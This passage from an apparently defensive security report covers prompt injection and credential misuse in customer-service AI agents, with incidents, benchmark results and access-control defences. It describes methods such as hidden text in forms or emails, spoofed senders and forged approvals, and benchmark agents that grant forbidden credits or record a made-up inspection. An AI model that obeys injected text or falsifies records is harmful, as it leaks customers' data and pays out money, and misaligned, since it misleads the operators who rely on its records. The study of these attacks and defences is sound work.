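A year later, the security company Capsule reported new attacks on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), text in a SharePoint form could make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker, and text in a public lead form could make an Agentforce agent email leads to one. Salesforce's earlier fix had dealt with web addresses, but the new attack sent the data by email.

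Both companies issued patches. Claw Times, a small site relaying a VentureBeat report, says Capsule found that Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. It also reports that Salesforce said its patch covered "the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for actions by email. That default goes further than the patch because it does not depend on recognising an attacker's wording.

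The OECD's public register of AI incidents lists Capsule's findings as *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary describes vulnerabilities that researchers discovered. Anyone who estimates how often attackers succeed by counting entries in such registers will therefore count demonstrations as losses.

### Agents that do not establish whom they are serving

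Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the security company built with Copilot Studio and filled with invented customers and card numbers. The company gave the agent a function that fetched one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking. When a customer asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the function three times and returned all three reservations, including the card details.

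The researchers had used a known injection to make the agent list its tools, but they needed only a plain question to get other people's bookings. As with Quarkslab's medical assistant, no code checked whether the person asking for a record was allowed to see it.

Tenable's researchers also asked the agent to change the price of their own trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The function that let customers edit dates and guest numbers, as they were entitled to do, also had permission to write to the price field. Under the definitions used here, this too is a case of the wrong requester rather than a wrong value, because the requester supplied the amount and a customer has no right to set the price.

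Checking who owns a booking depends on knowing who is asking, which is less certain than it seems when an agent works by email. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report on research that De Ceukelaire presented at the DEF CON security conference. They write for Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The research earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends.

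Some of the tested agents trusted the sender's address shown in an email, which the sender can falsify. The agent looked up the victim's account and replied as if the victim had written, and the attacker could arrange to receive a copy of the reply. Elsewhere, the mail system verified one address in a message while the agent looked up the account for a different one in the same message. In another case, the attacker signed in legitimately, but two programs interpreted an unusual email address differently and the company's system returned someone else's profile.

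These findings show a weakness in delegated credentials. If the shop's agent mistakes the attacker for the victim, it receives a credential for the victim's account, and every later check passes. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not name the companies or say how much each finding earned, but the bounties suggest that companies accepted at least some of the flaws as real. When the researchers showed that hidden text in an email could make the assistant in Google's Chrome browser leak a case identifier through a reply address, Chrome's programme marked the report "Won't Fix".

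### Meta's account-recovery tool

In spring 2026, attackers exploited on a large scale a failure to verify identity in High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted support tool for Instagram users locked out of their accounts. The tool could send users a password reset link, and the attackers used it to obtain links for accounts they did not own.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, reports 37 users in that state. The company counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had not enabled two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It calls the Nebraska figure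 an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords.

Meta does not know what information the outsiders viewed, if any. They could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. SecurityWeek lists the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora among those reportedly compromised. Attackers also took and resold short, sought-after usernames, two of which were reportedly worth more than $1 million combined.

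Press accounts and Meta's filings differ on the cause. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes attackers who told the assistant to add a new email address to an account and received a reset link there. The article cites a security site, The CyberSec Guru, which calls the incident a textbook confused deputy, and the article concludes that the attack was essentially a prompt injection. Meta wrote to Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended". Meta said a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the address the requester supplied matched the one on the account.

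If The Decoder is right, the attackers persuaded a model to do something it should have refused. Better training or stricter instructions would make the attack harder but never impossible, and Meta would have to worry about every other action the assistant could take. If Meta is right, the model's judgement hardly mattered, because an ordinary web form using the same code would have sent the same link. In that case, comparing two email addresses would stop the attack whatever the attacker wrote.

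The published facts fit Meta's explanation better. By The Decoder's own account, the attackers asked for a service the tool was built to provide, and the safeguard was missing from the API that the assistant called. The attack as described could have worked without the attackers' text overriding Meta's instructions. Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI product, but its explanation amounts to admitting that it left out a basic check on password resets.

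Its claim that the tool worked properly is still too generous. The assistant and the code behind it formed one system, and Meta gave that system the power to reset passwords. It used that power for people who had no right to the accounts, so the confused-deputy label and the wrong-requester mismatch apply on either reading. However, the case is not a confirmed example of prompt injection causing harm at scale.

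The sources also disagree on details that affect the size of the incident. The Decoder reports that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, whereas Meta wrote that they could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Meta's count excludes accounts with two-factor authentication, so the true total could exceed 20,225 if The Decoder is correct. The Decoder also dates an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before the discovery date in Meta's filings, and cites mentions of the method on Telegram from late March. The misuse therefore lasted at least six weeks, and perhaps two months.

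Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users verify their identity again. It committed to fixing the email check before relaunching the tool and to reviewing similar recovery processes. The CyberSec Guru reported another method, in which attackers went through Facebook's recovery process and got the assistant to enter a supposed development mode. That would be much closer to prompt injection, but the report comes from one site and Meta's filings do not cover it.

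### Evidence of refund losses

The public evidence on refunds consists of demonstrations, tests and scenarios. Tenable's free trip involved an invented booking. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give an example in which an attacker writes an email that appears to quote an earlier approval from the company's support staff. The support software displays the quotation as a real message from an operator, and the agent treats it as internal approval for a $4,200 refund. They name no company and report no loss from it.

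The customer in that example requested and wanted the refund, so its purpose is not in doubt. But the customer had no right to a refund without approval, and the agent accepted evidence of approval that the customer had written. An approval stored in the shop's order system, where customers can't write, would not have this weakness.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scenario in which hidden text makes a shopping agent issue a refund without proof that the customer has returned the goods. It suggests that criminals could use automated accounts to start 10,000 false returns in an hour. This number is a forecast and does not come from an observed attack.

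The lack of confirmed losses is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A company that exposes personal data often has to notify the authorities, which is why Meta's case is public in such detail, but a shop that pays an improper $90 refund usually has no such duty. The shop may not notice the refund, because the agent used a valid credential and the payment looks like any other refund in the log. Monitoring for data leaks would not reveal the theft either, because a thief who receives the money directly does not need to extract data.

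Injected text has reached working agents outside research settings. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that Alibaba's cloud business had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. The case involved data rather than money, and the sender was an established company whose services an agent might have good reason to use.

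### The cases compared

| Case | Untrusted text | Credential | Permitted action and exit channel | Mismatch | Evidence | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Analysis on Supabase | Support ticket | Service account exempt from row-level security | Read a private table; copy it into the attacker's ticket | Wrong purpose | Demonstration | Advised against connecting agents to production data |
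| AppOmni on ServiceNow | Support ticket | Administrator's delegated privileges | Read one ticket and edit another; text appears in the attacker's ticket | Wrong purpose | Demonstration | Called it intended; updated documentation |
| Noma on Salesforce | Public lead form | Agent's access to the CRM | Read leads; data leaves in an image address | Wrong purpose | Demonstration | Enforced trusted addresses; recovered the domain |
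| Sharbat on Copilot Studio | Email to the agent | Agent's own file and CRM connections | Read records; email them to the attacker | Wrong requester | Demonstration on a replica | Issued a fix; paid $8,000 |
| Tenable on Copilot Studio | Customer's chat message | Agent's access to all bookings | Read bookings and change a price; card details appear in the chat | Wrong requester | Test with invented data | None reported |
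| Outsiders using Meta's recovery tool | Request with the attacker's email address | Tool's authority to reset passwords | Send a reset link to the attacker's address | Wrong requester | Real harm; up to 20,225 people by Meta's count | Disabled the tool; promised to fix the email check |
| Ayoub and De Ceukelaire on false senders | Email in a victim's name | Agent's access to customer accounts | Read account data; the reply reaches the attacker | Wrong requester | Bug bounty research; companies unnamed | Paid bounties, not itemised by finding |
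| Ayoub and De Ceukelaire on forged approval | Email with an invented approval | Agent's authority to pay refunds | Pay $4,200; no data needs to leave | Wrong requester | Example without a confirmed loss | None reported |

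## How often models follow injected instructions

Operators cannot yet rely on models to refuse injected instructions. The strongest models make unauthorised calls much less often than cheap ones, and one made no such calls in a test of indirect injection. But the results change sharply with the wording of the attack and how many tries the attacker gets.

Published percentages also differ in whether they report attempts or executions. The attempt rate is the share of trials in which the model issues the unauthorised call, whether or not anything stops it. The execution rate is the share in which the call takes effect. If the shop's agent requests an export in response to 20 of 100 hostile tickets, and ordinary code rejects 15 of those requests, the attempt rate is 20% and the execution rate is 5%. The attempt rate is useful for choosing a model, but the execution rate is a better guide to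 losses because it describes the whole system.

Both rates count only trials that contain an attack. If one of the shop's 1,000 daily tickets is hostile, an attempt rate of 20% means about one unauthorised call every five days, not 200 a day.

Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, established the usual way to measure indirect injection, which is to give an agent an ordinary task, put a hostile instruction in the material it reads, and record what it does. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that InjecAgent does not execute the agent's tool calls, so it can measure only how often agents attempt the injected action. AgentDojo lets agents operate tools in a simulated environment. Later studies still cite both benchmarks, but companies have since replaced most of the models first tested on them.

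### Low-cost and flagship models

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares 27 models. The attacker controls text that the agent reads, such as an email or a support ticket, and wants the agent to make a harmful call. A trial counts against the model if it issues the unauthorised call or outputs a marker string planted to reveal a successful attack. A fixed program scores each trial, which avoids the errors of a model acting as judge. Nothing in the test environment reaches a real system, so the results are attempt rates.

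The 12 low-cost models had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air failed every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed 98%. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 failed 8.7% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro failed none. Both groups contained models with unusually high rates, so price alone is a poor guide to a model's behavior.

This research used attacks written by one person, a single delivery method and only one turn for the attacker. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. The low-cost group consists of models suited to high-volume work, but the paper does not claim that any particular company uses them. The zero result is also uncertain, because a model that fails none of 50 trials could still have a true attempt rate of nearly 6%.

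The comparison still matters to the shop, which could save money by using a cheaper model for its 1,000 tickets a day. If the averages held for those tickets, that choice would roughly triple the unauthorised calls that other defences have to stop.

In another of Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the attempt rate was 100% but the execution rate was zero. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each powered a simulated payment agent that read a deceptive request to change where money should go. Each attempted the unauthorised payout in all 10 trials, but ScopeGate, a policy check outside the model, denied every attempt.

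### Why a request that fits the task succeeds more often

Mellafe Zuvic also compared a crude version, which was a plain request for a harmful action, with a task-framed version, which presented the same action as necessary to finish the user's task.

| Model | Attempt rate, crude request | Attempt rate, task-framed request | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% | 70 |
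| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 74 |

The increases are too large to be due to chance. Someone who tested Gemma 3 only with crude requests would have concluded that it was immune.

The effect is not universal. For Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, task framing lowered the rate from 24% to 4% in Spanish. It raised the rate from 32% to 52% in English, though that change could be due to chance. The model may resist such requests better in Spanish, but Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed version without its normal tool-calling format, and either change could have affected the result.

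These trials measure the effect but don't isolate its cause. It may be that the model has to work out at each step which action would help complete the task. A ticket that requests the customer list is plainly out of place when an employee has asked about a late parcel. But if the employee has asked for a refund, a ticket saying that the customer's old card has closed and giving a new one seems to contain information the agent needs, and honest customers write such tickets too.

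In the webpage experiment by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, the same planted command succeeded far more often when it registered strongly as coming from the user, which supports this explanation.

Framing an injected instruction as part of the agent's task can also change what is wrong with the requested action. A crude export request has the wrong purpose, while a refund framed as part of the task may have only the wrong destination, which also makes it harder for an employee reading the log to notice.

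### Customers who argue with the agent

In a customer-facing deployment, the attacker can talk to the agent directly and respond to its refusals. A false story about an order can be enough, without hidden text or anything that looks like a command.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, τ-break, from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with written company policies. For the airline tasks, they ran an agent that ignored the policy and compared its calls with the correct ones. They inspected the differences by hand and kept 20 cases in which the customer wanted something the policy forbade. For the retail tasks, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which produced 30 more cases.

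Nakash and colleagues' attacking system, CRAFT, uses several models. One finds the parts of the policy that block what the customer wants, others plan a false story and list the facts to leave out, and another talks to the agent. An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes the specific forbidden call the customer wanted. They tested no policy check outside the model, so their success rates measure how often the agent attempts that call.

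CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of single attempts against an airline agent running on GPT-4o. A simulated customer who asked for the same things without a strategy succeeded in 42.5%, and a well-known jailbreak prompt succeeded in 35.0%. CRAFT's success rate fell to 46.6% without the model that plans its false story, so most of its advantage came from planning.

The retail results were much lower, from 2.5% for GPT-4o to 31.7% for Qwen2.5. The retail figures of 6.7% and 46.7% that Nakash and colleagues quote in their discussion are for attackers who get four tries. They calculate the chance of at least one success in k tries from n trials, of which c succeeded:

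pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four trials per case, pass@4 is the share of cases in which at least one trial succeeded. For GPT-4o, that was 17 of the 20 airline cases and 2 of the 30 retail cases.

The single-try rate alone doesn't predict the effect of repeated tries. In the airline tests, at least one of four tries succeeded 85% of the time, compared with the 99% expected if each try had an independent 70% chance. Some requests failed every time while others nearly always worked, so an attacker who can choose what to ask for gains more than one who repeats a request that the agent handles well.

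The models in this study all date from 2024, and CRAFT had the agent's full policy, which an outside customer might not have. The difference between the airline and retail results also shows that an attack's success depends heavily on the rule it targets. An agent can satisfy an authentication rule by performing a definite step, whereas an airline customer can falsely claim to have insurance or a cancelled flight and hope that the agent doesn't check.

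*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) covered more kinds of business with a simpler test. Zhang wrote 100 attack scripts for ten settings, including an airline, a bank and a shopping hotline, and tried them on five models. The estimated success rates, adjusted for setting and judge, were 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Attacks again succeeded most often in airline support, at about 56%, while the second-hand marketplace had one of the lowest rates, at a few per cent.

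The models had no tools, so these figures are neither attempt rates nor execution rates. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only the first reply from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Each judge also scored its own replies. A chatbot that promises a refund might not have called the refund function, and one that refuses at first might give in later. Zhang's results are more useful for choosing which situations to test than for estimating how much money an agent would pay out.

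### What TACT-Bench measured

TACT-Bench tests an agent with working tools against a persistent customer. Its simulated shop has 33 tools, a database and a written policy that explicitly forbids what each attacker wants. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the main tests, plays the attacking customer, with a cover story and a list of persuasion tactics. It can't see the policy or the tools, and it adapts its approach to the agent's replies.

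The benchmark contains 2,852 tasks, but its figures for unauthorised actions cover a much smaller set. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 17 hostile scenarios and made nine versions of each with different customers and orders, so each of six models faced 153 hostile tasks. With no added defence, the agents took an unauthorised action in an average of 17.3% of these conversations. The remaining tasks are legitimate requests, the same attacks in other conversational styles, and attacks that follow an unrelated legitimate request.

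The overall failure rate for those 153 tasks is much higher, at 39.3%, because it also includes failures to help with permitted requests. After an attack fails, the simulated customer asks for something the policy permits, and the agent fails the task if it doesn't provide it. Counting these failures is reasonable for measuring service, but they reveal little about credential misuse. The table lists the two kinds of failure separately, along with the rate of forbidden calls on legitimate requests.

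| Model | Unauthorised action under attack | Only failed to complete the permitted request | Forbidden call on a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 22.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4% | 20.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.5% | 19.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5% | 23.5% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 5.8% |

A model can fail a conversation without making a forbidden call. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 14 scored conversations in two scenarios, one about changing a recovery email and the other about a refund without a return. But it made forbidden calls in only nine conversations in the entire set, so at least five of the 14 must have failed because the model didn't complete the permitted request.

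In the recorded conversations, agents gave in to customers without any hostile command. In one, a customer claimed that a supervisor had approved a store credit and that the agent's records were out of date. The agent had already refused twice, but it issued the $129.99 credit to see whether the system would accept it, then treated the success as proof of the approval. In another, Mistral Large 3 explained that a technician had to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop could replace it. The customer replied as if the inspection were complete, and the agent shipped a new sofa and recorded a made-up inspection result.

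Claude Opus 4.8 handled the store-credit scenario differently, refusing throughout a conversation of 15 customer messages and then making the permitted refund to a gift card already on the account. But a model that rarely follows injected instructions on average may still follow them in some scenarios or on some runs.

Agents failed more often when the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation. The average failure rate rose from 39.3% to 56.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 28.2% to 42.2%. These figures include permitted requests that the agent failed to complete. In a test with two of the models, sending the policy again before the attack did not lower the rate. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the rise to trust built up by the earlier request. This explanation fits their comparisons with other long conversations, but such trust is hard to observe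 directly.

They also tested two guards that check calls before they change anything. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules written from the shop's policy, and Policy-Guard has another model review the call and the conversation. On the 153 hostile tasks, Tool-Guard reduced the share of conversations with an unauthorised action from 17.3% to 8.4%, and Policy-Guard to 6.6%.

The Tool-Guard figure appears to count only forbidden actions that took effect. Tool-Guard blocked at least one call in about 8.5% of hostile conversations on average, which nearly matches the 8.9-percentage-point fall in the rate. If the figure had included blocked calls, it should have fallen much less. The agents probably still attempted forbidden actions about as often as before, and the guard stopped roughly half of them.

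Policy-Guard stopped slightly more attacks than Tool-Guard, but in 8.1% of conversations about legitimate requests, it blocked an authorised call and never approved it. Tool-Guard blocked no authorised calls in any of the conversations about legitimate requests.

All the customers were simulated, and the nine versions of each scenario are too alike to count as independent tests. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues allowed for this similarity, the margin of error on one model's overall failure rate grew from about 8 percentage points to about 18. Small differences between neighbouring models in the table therefore mean little.

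### Leaks and forbidden calls without an attacker

Agents also mishandle data when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including answering questions about orders, processing refunds and handling technical support tickets. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely.

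Some agents completed the task but read more records than they needed or sent information to the wrong person. The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 specific yes-or-no questions for each task. For instance, to check whether an email contained a password, the judge model examined the call that sent the email, because the agent's final message might not mention the password.

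They also marked the question about the email's contents as not applicable if the agent never sent the email, because otherwise an agent that couldn't do the work would have looked safe.

These results give the shop a baseline. If its agent includes another customer's address in a reply to a hostile ticket, the attack may not be the cause, because the agent might do the same with an honest ticket. TACT-Bench allows a rough comparison. Its three open-weight models made forbidden calls on 4% to 7% of legitimate requests, so part of their rate of roughly 24% under attack may be ordinary error. The other three made none on legitimate requests, which suggests the attacks caused their unauthorised actions.

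### Prompts, training and filters

The easiest defence is to instruct the model more firmly. Nakash and colleagues tried telling agents that the policy outranks the customer, repeating the policy before every response, and repeating only its relevant parts. Telling them the policy came first did little. Repeating the relevant parts worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded against that defence in more than 80% of cases on average when it had four tries.

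Developers can also train a model to resist injection by giving it tasks whose material contains a planted instruction and rewarding responses that complete the task and ignore the instruction. One method, preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of responses so that the better one becomes more likely. This training can make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them. The model must also still act on legitimate requests in a ticket, and task-framed attacks exploit this by presenting the injected instruction as part of the task.

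An input filter is a separate classifier that examines text before the agent reads it and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Microsoft's fix for the Copilot Studio agent that Sharbat attacked seems to have relied mainly on one. Filters can stop known attacks with few resources, but they also block some legitimate text. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of the shop's tickets, about ten customers a day would need help from an employee. Zhang cites research in which attackers evaded filters by disguising the text.

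A filter is least useful against TACT-Bench conversations, where the damaging message may be an ordinary sentence from a customer agreeing to a replacement. The shop can't tell from that sentence whether the inspection took place, so it would have to check separately.

Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it, and researchers who did so have defeated many published defences. A low attempt rate against a fixed set of attacks therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

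## Listing what the agent can reach, and narrowing its credential

An operator who cannot rely on the model to refuse injected instructions can still limit their effect by restricting what the agent can do. For example, an agent with no export function cannot export the customer list, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so. Before removing any access, the operator needs a list of what the agent can reach.

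OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests three measures for such a list. The reachable surface is all the data, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before an independent decision intervenes. In the shop, that outcome is releasing 200,000 records, because nothing interrupts the agent between the export and the reply.

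### The shop's inventory

Strangers influence the agent through text, and most data also gets out through text. For each place the agent reads or writes, the operator should record who can read it and who can write to it.

| Place | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | The employee | Staff and the agent |
| Ticket, with attachments and replies | The customer, staff and the agent | The customer, staff and the agent |
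| Order record | The order system, with a name, address and delivery note typed by the customer | Staff, the agent and the customer who placed the order |
| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers, or a vendor that supplied the connector | Developers and the agent |
| Agent's answer to the employee | The agent | The employee, and an outside server if the screen loads images |
| Export file | The agent | Anyone who receives the file or can open its folder |

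The customer can write to the ticket and read whatever the agent writes there, so a reply can carry data out. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent copied a private table into the attacker's own ticket. Blocking unknown web addresses would not help, because the data leaves in the replies that the shop is supposed to send its customers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible routes out "almost limitless" and gives loading an image and offering a link for the user to click as examples.

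The order record is easier to overlook because staff may think of the order database as the shop's own data. The record includes a delivery note typed by the customer, and text injected there could reach the agent even when no one has asked it to read a ticket.

The operator also needs to list the tools. All five of the shop's tools use the service account.

| Tool | Effect | Reach | Can the shop undo it? |
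|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Gives the agent one order | Every order | Not once the data has left |
| Search customers | Gives the agent matching records | 200,000 customers | Not once the data has left |
| Issue a refund | Pays out money | Every order | Only if it can recover the payment |
| Export records | Creates a file of records | 200,000 customers | It can delete the file but not copies sent elsewhere |
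| Send a reply | Sends text to a customer | Every open ticket | No |

OpenAI discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring approval before it sends anything restricts one way of disclosing data, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted action. The inventory should therefore cover what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

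An inventory can become outdated even when the agent's code stays the same, for example if an update adds a write function to a connector that could only read data. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever a tool or its description changes. They also warn about "shadow agents", which employees set up with shared keys or their own access and which appear in no inventory. Microsoft (2026) describes how an agent can gradually gain too much access. A team gives it a broad reading role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the new work requires.

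### Agents that pass tasks to one another

Suppose the shop divides the work among three agents. One sorts tickets, another searches and exports customer records, and a third sends replies. No single agent can both read a hostile ticket and send out the customer list. But if the sorting agent can give the records agent a task, and the records agent can pass its results to the reply agent, together they can do everything the original agent could. The ServiceNow attack relied on one agent enlisting another in this way.

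*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by a company's different agents may combine, so that the company can find dangerous combinations before the agents run. The same applies to a single agent with several tools. Microsoft points out that access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system but together allow actions that nobody approved as a whole.

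For the inventory, agents that can pass tasks to one another should count as one agent with all their inputs, tools and outputs, unless something reduces their authority at each handover. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a rule for doing so. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) contains the permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, together with a set X of prohibited combinations of actions. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the second agent receives:

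S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it is bound by the prohibitions in either. It therefore can't reach anything that the first agent can't.

The prohibited combinations are necessary because an agent with permission to read confidential records and send messages can leak the records without exceeding either permission. Muruaga tested the full system on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether a model resisted the injection. Data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The protection also lowered the agents' utility scores by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings.

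Prohibiting the agent from sending anything after reading would block every useful reply. The shop would have to define "read the order behind this ticket" and "search all customers" as different actions, and prohibit replies only after a search. Even this would inconvenience staff who need to search before answering.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's quick test for an inventory is whether the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to data theft. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people who connect their own tools to avoid it entirely. The shop's agent has all three because it can access the order system, reads tickets and sends replies.

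Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers harmful actions as well as leaks. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it must not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check.

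The shop could remove A from its monthly export by giving the agent only the manager's request and no customer-written text. Without B, the agent could answer questions from the shop's published returns policy but could not look up an order. Without C, it could read tickets and orders and draft a reply, but an employee would send the reply and pay any refund. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web first, then permanently disable outside communication before opening internal systems.

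The trifecta is a test for data theft, but a refund can be harmful without any private data leaving the system. An agent that can read tickets and issue refunds, but cannot see customer records or send messages, lacks two of the trifecta's three elements. A hostile ticket could still lead it to pay out $90.

Meta's rule does count a refund, because paying one changes state. But whether this agent needs supervision depends on how the reviewer interprets B. If B means only private data, the agent has just A and C and may run unsupervised. The safer reading counts the payment system as a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

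Under both tests, an agent has access to private data whether it can read one order or 200,000 records. Ignoring the amount matters most in a customer-facing deployment, where the customer's messages are untrusted and the answers go back to the customer. The shop cannot remove the messages or the answers without ending the service, but it can reduce how much private data the agent can reach. Meta presents the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its work requires.

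### Service accounts, delegated credentials and row-level security

The shop's service account gives the agent the same access whoever it is serving. A delegated credential would limit the agent to what the current customer or employee may do. According to Microsoft, teams often fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's authority or a mixture of the two. When they do, the logs may show after an incident which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

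A database can enforce a customer's access limits through row-level security. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, such as "the order belongs to the logged-in customer", and the database applies it to every query. Even if the agent sends a query for all orders, the database returns only that customer's.

Some credentials are exempt from row-level security. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the three roles in the Supabase demonstration. Customers used a role that could create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff had a role that could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a service key that bypasses row-level security by design.

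If the agent had used the support role, its query for the private table would have failed, whatever instructions the ticket contained. Pomerium, which sells gateways that control agents' access to tools, argues that companies need one, but the narrower role already existed in the demonstration. In September 2025, Supabase said it was working on access tokens with explicit limits on tools and data.

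### Taking the customer's identity from the session

Row-level security protects customers only if the database receives the right identity, which should come from the login session, not from the model. Quarkslab suggests that its medical assistant's function either compare the requested patient number with the one in the session, or take no patient number and look up the logged-in patient. After repairing the function, Quarkslab repeated the injection with the weaker of its two sets of standing instructions, and the attempt to read another patient's record failed.

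A shop customer may have several orders, so the model still needs to supply an order number. The function can limit its search to the orders of the customer in the session. In the staff-facing deployment, the login belongs to an employee, but the ticket system records which account opened the ticket, and ordinary code can pass that account to the order function. If the ticket's author gives the number of someone else's order, such as order 5120, the function finds nothing.

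This change prevents the wrong-requester failure and one kind of wrong-values failure. A refund's amount and destination still need separate checks.

### Passing a person's authority between systems

If the agent and the order system are separate services, the customer's identity has to pass between them in a form that the order system can verify. OAuth, a widely used protocol, lets a person authorise an application to act on their account without giving it their password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, a standards document from January 2020, add a way to exchange one token for another. In the shop it would work as follows:

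1. The customer logs in, and the authorisation server issues a token for that customer.
2. Ordinary code around the model sends this token to the server, together with a token identifying the agent, and requests access to the order system.
3. The server checks whether the agent may act for the customer and issues a new token that names both.
4. The order system applies the customer's limits and records both names in its log.

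This is delegation, though the standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token represents the customer alone. Impersonation can enforce the same limits on data, but the agent's actions then look the same as the customer's in the order system's log.

Muruaga explains that the token can record a chain of actors and restrict who may act for whom. But the standard does not require the server to calculate a narrower scope at each handover, and it does not prohibit combinations of permitted actions. If the shop's sorting agent passes a task to its records agent, the token may list both agents and still grant too much access.

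Systems from different vendors may also record the delegation chain differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent an agent acting for a user. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and verifying the full chain across several token exchanges. Both are drafts, so a company cannot assume its existing products follow them.

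### Short-lived and read-only credentials

OpenAI recommends issuing a token for each task and exchanging it for short-lived credentials limited to a particular resource and action. It also advises keeping credentials out of the text the model reads. These precautions reduce the damage if someone steals a credential, but prompt injection does not require theft. An injected agent can export the customer list before a five-minute token expires.

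Short credential lifetimes help more when a dangerous permission exists only during the tasks that need it. Microsoft recommends a minimal role for everyday work, with extra permissions that expire when the job that needs them ends. The shop's agent could then answer tickets without export permission and receive it only for the monthly report. The manager must request the extra permission through a trusted screen, because if the model could obtain it by asking, an injected instruction could make it do so.

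A read-only credential would stop the agent from issuing refunds or changing records, but it would not keep data private. In the shop, the agent could still read a record and then disclose it through the separate tool for sending replies. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even when its connector is in read-only mode. Using different roles for reading and writing, as Microsoft advises, reduces the damage each tool can do, but the operator still has to consider what the tools can do together.

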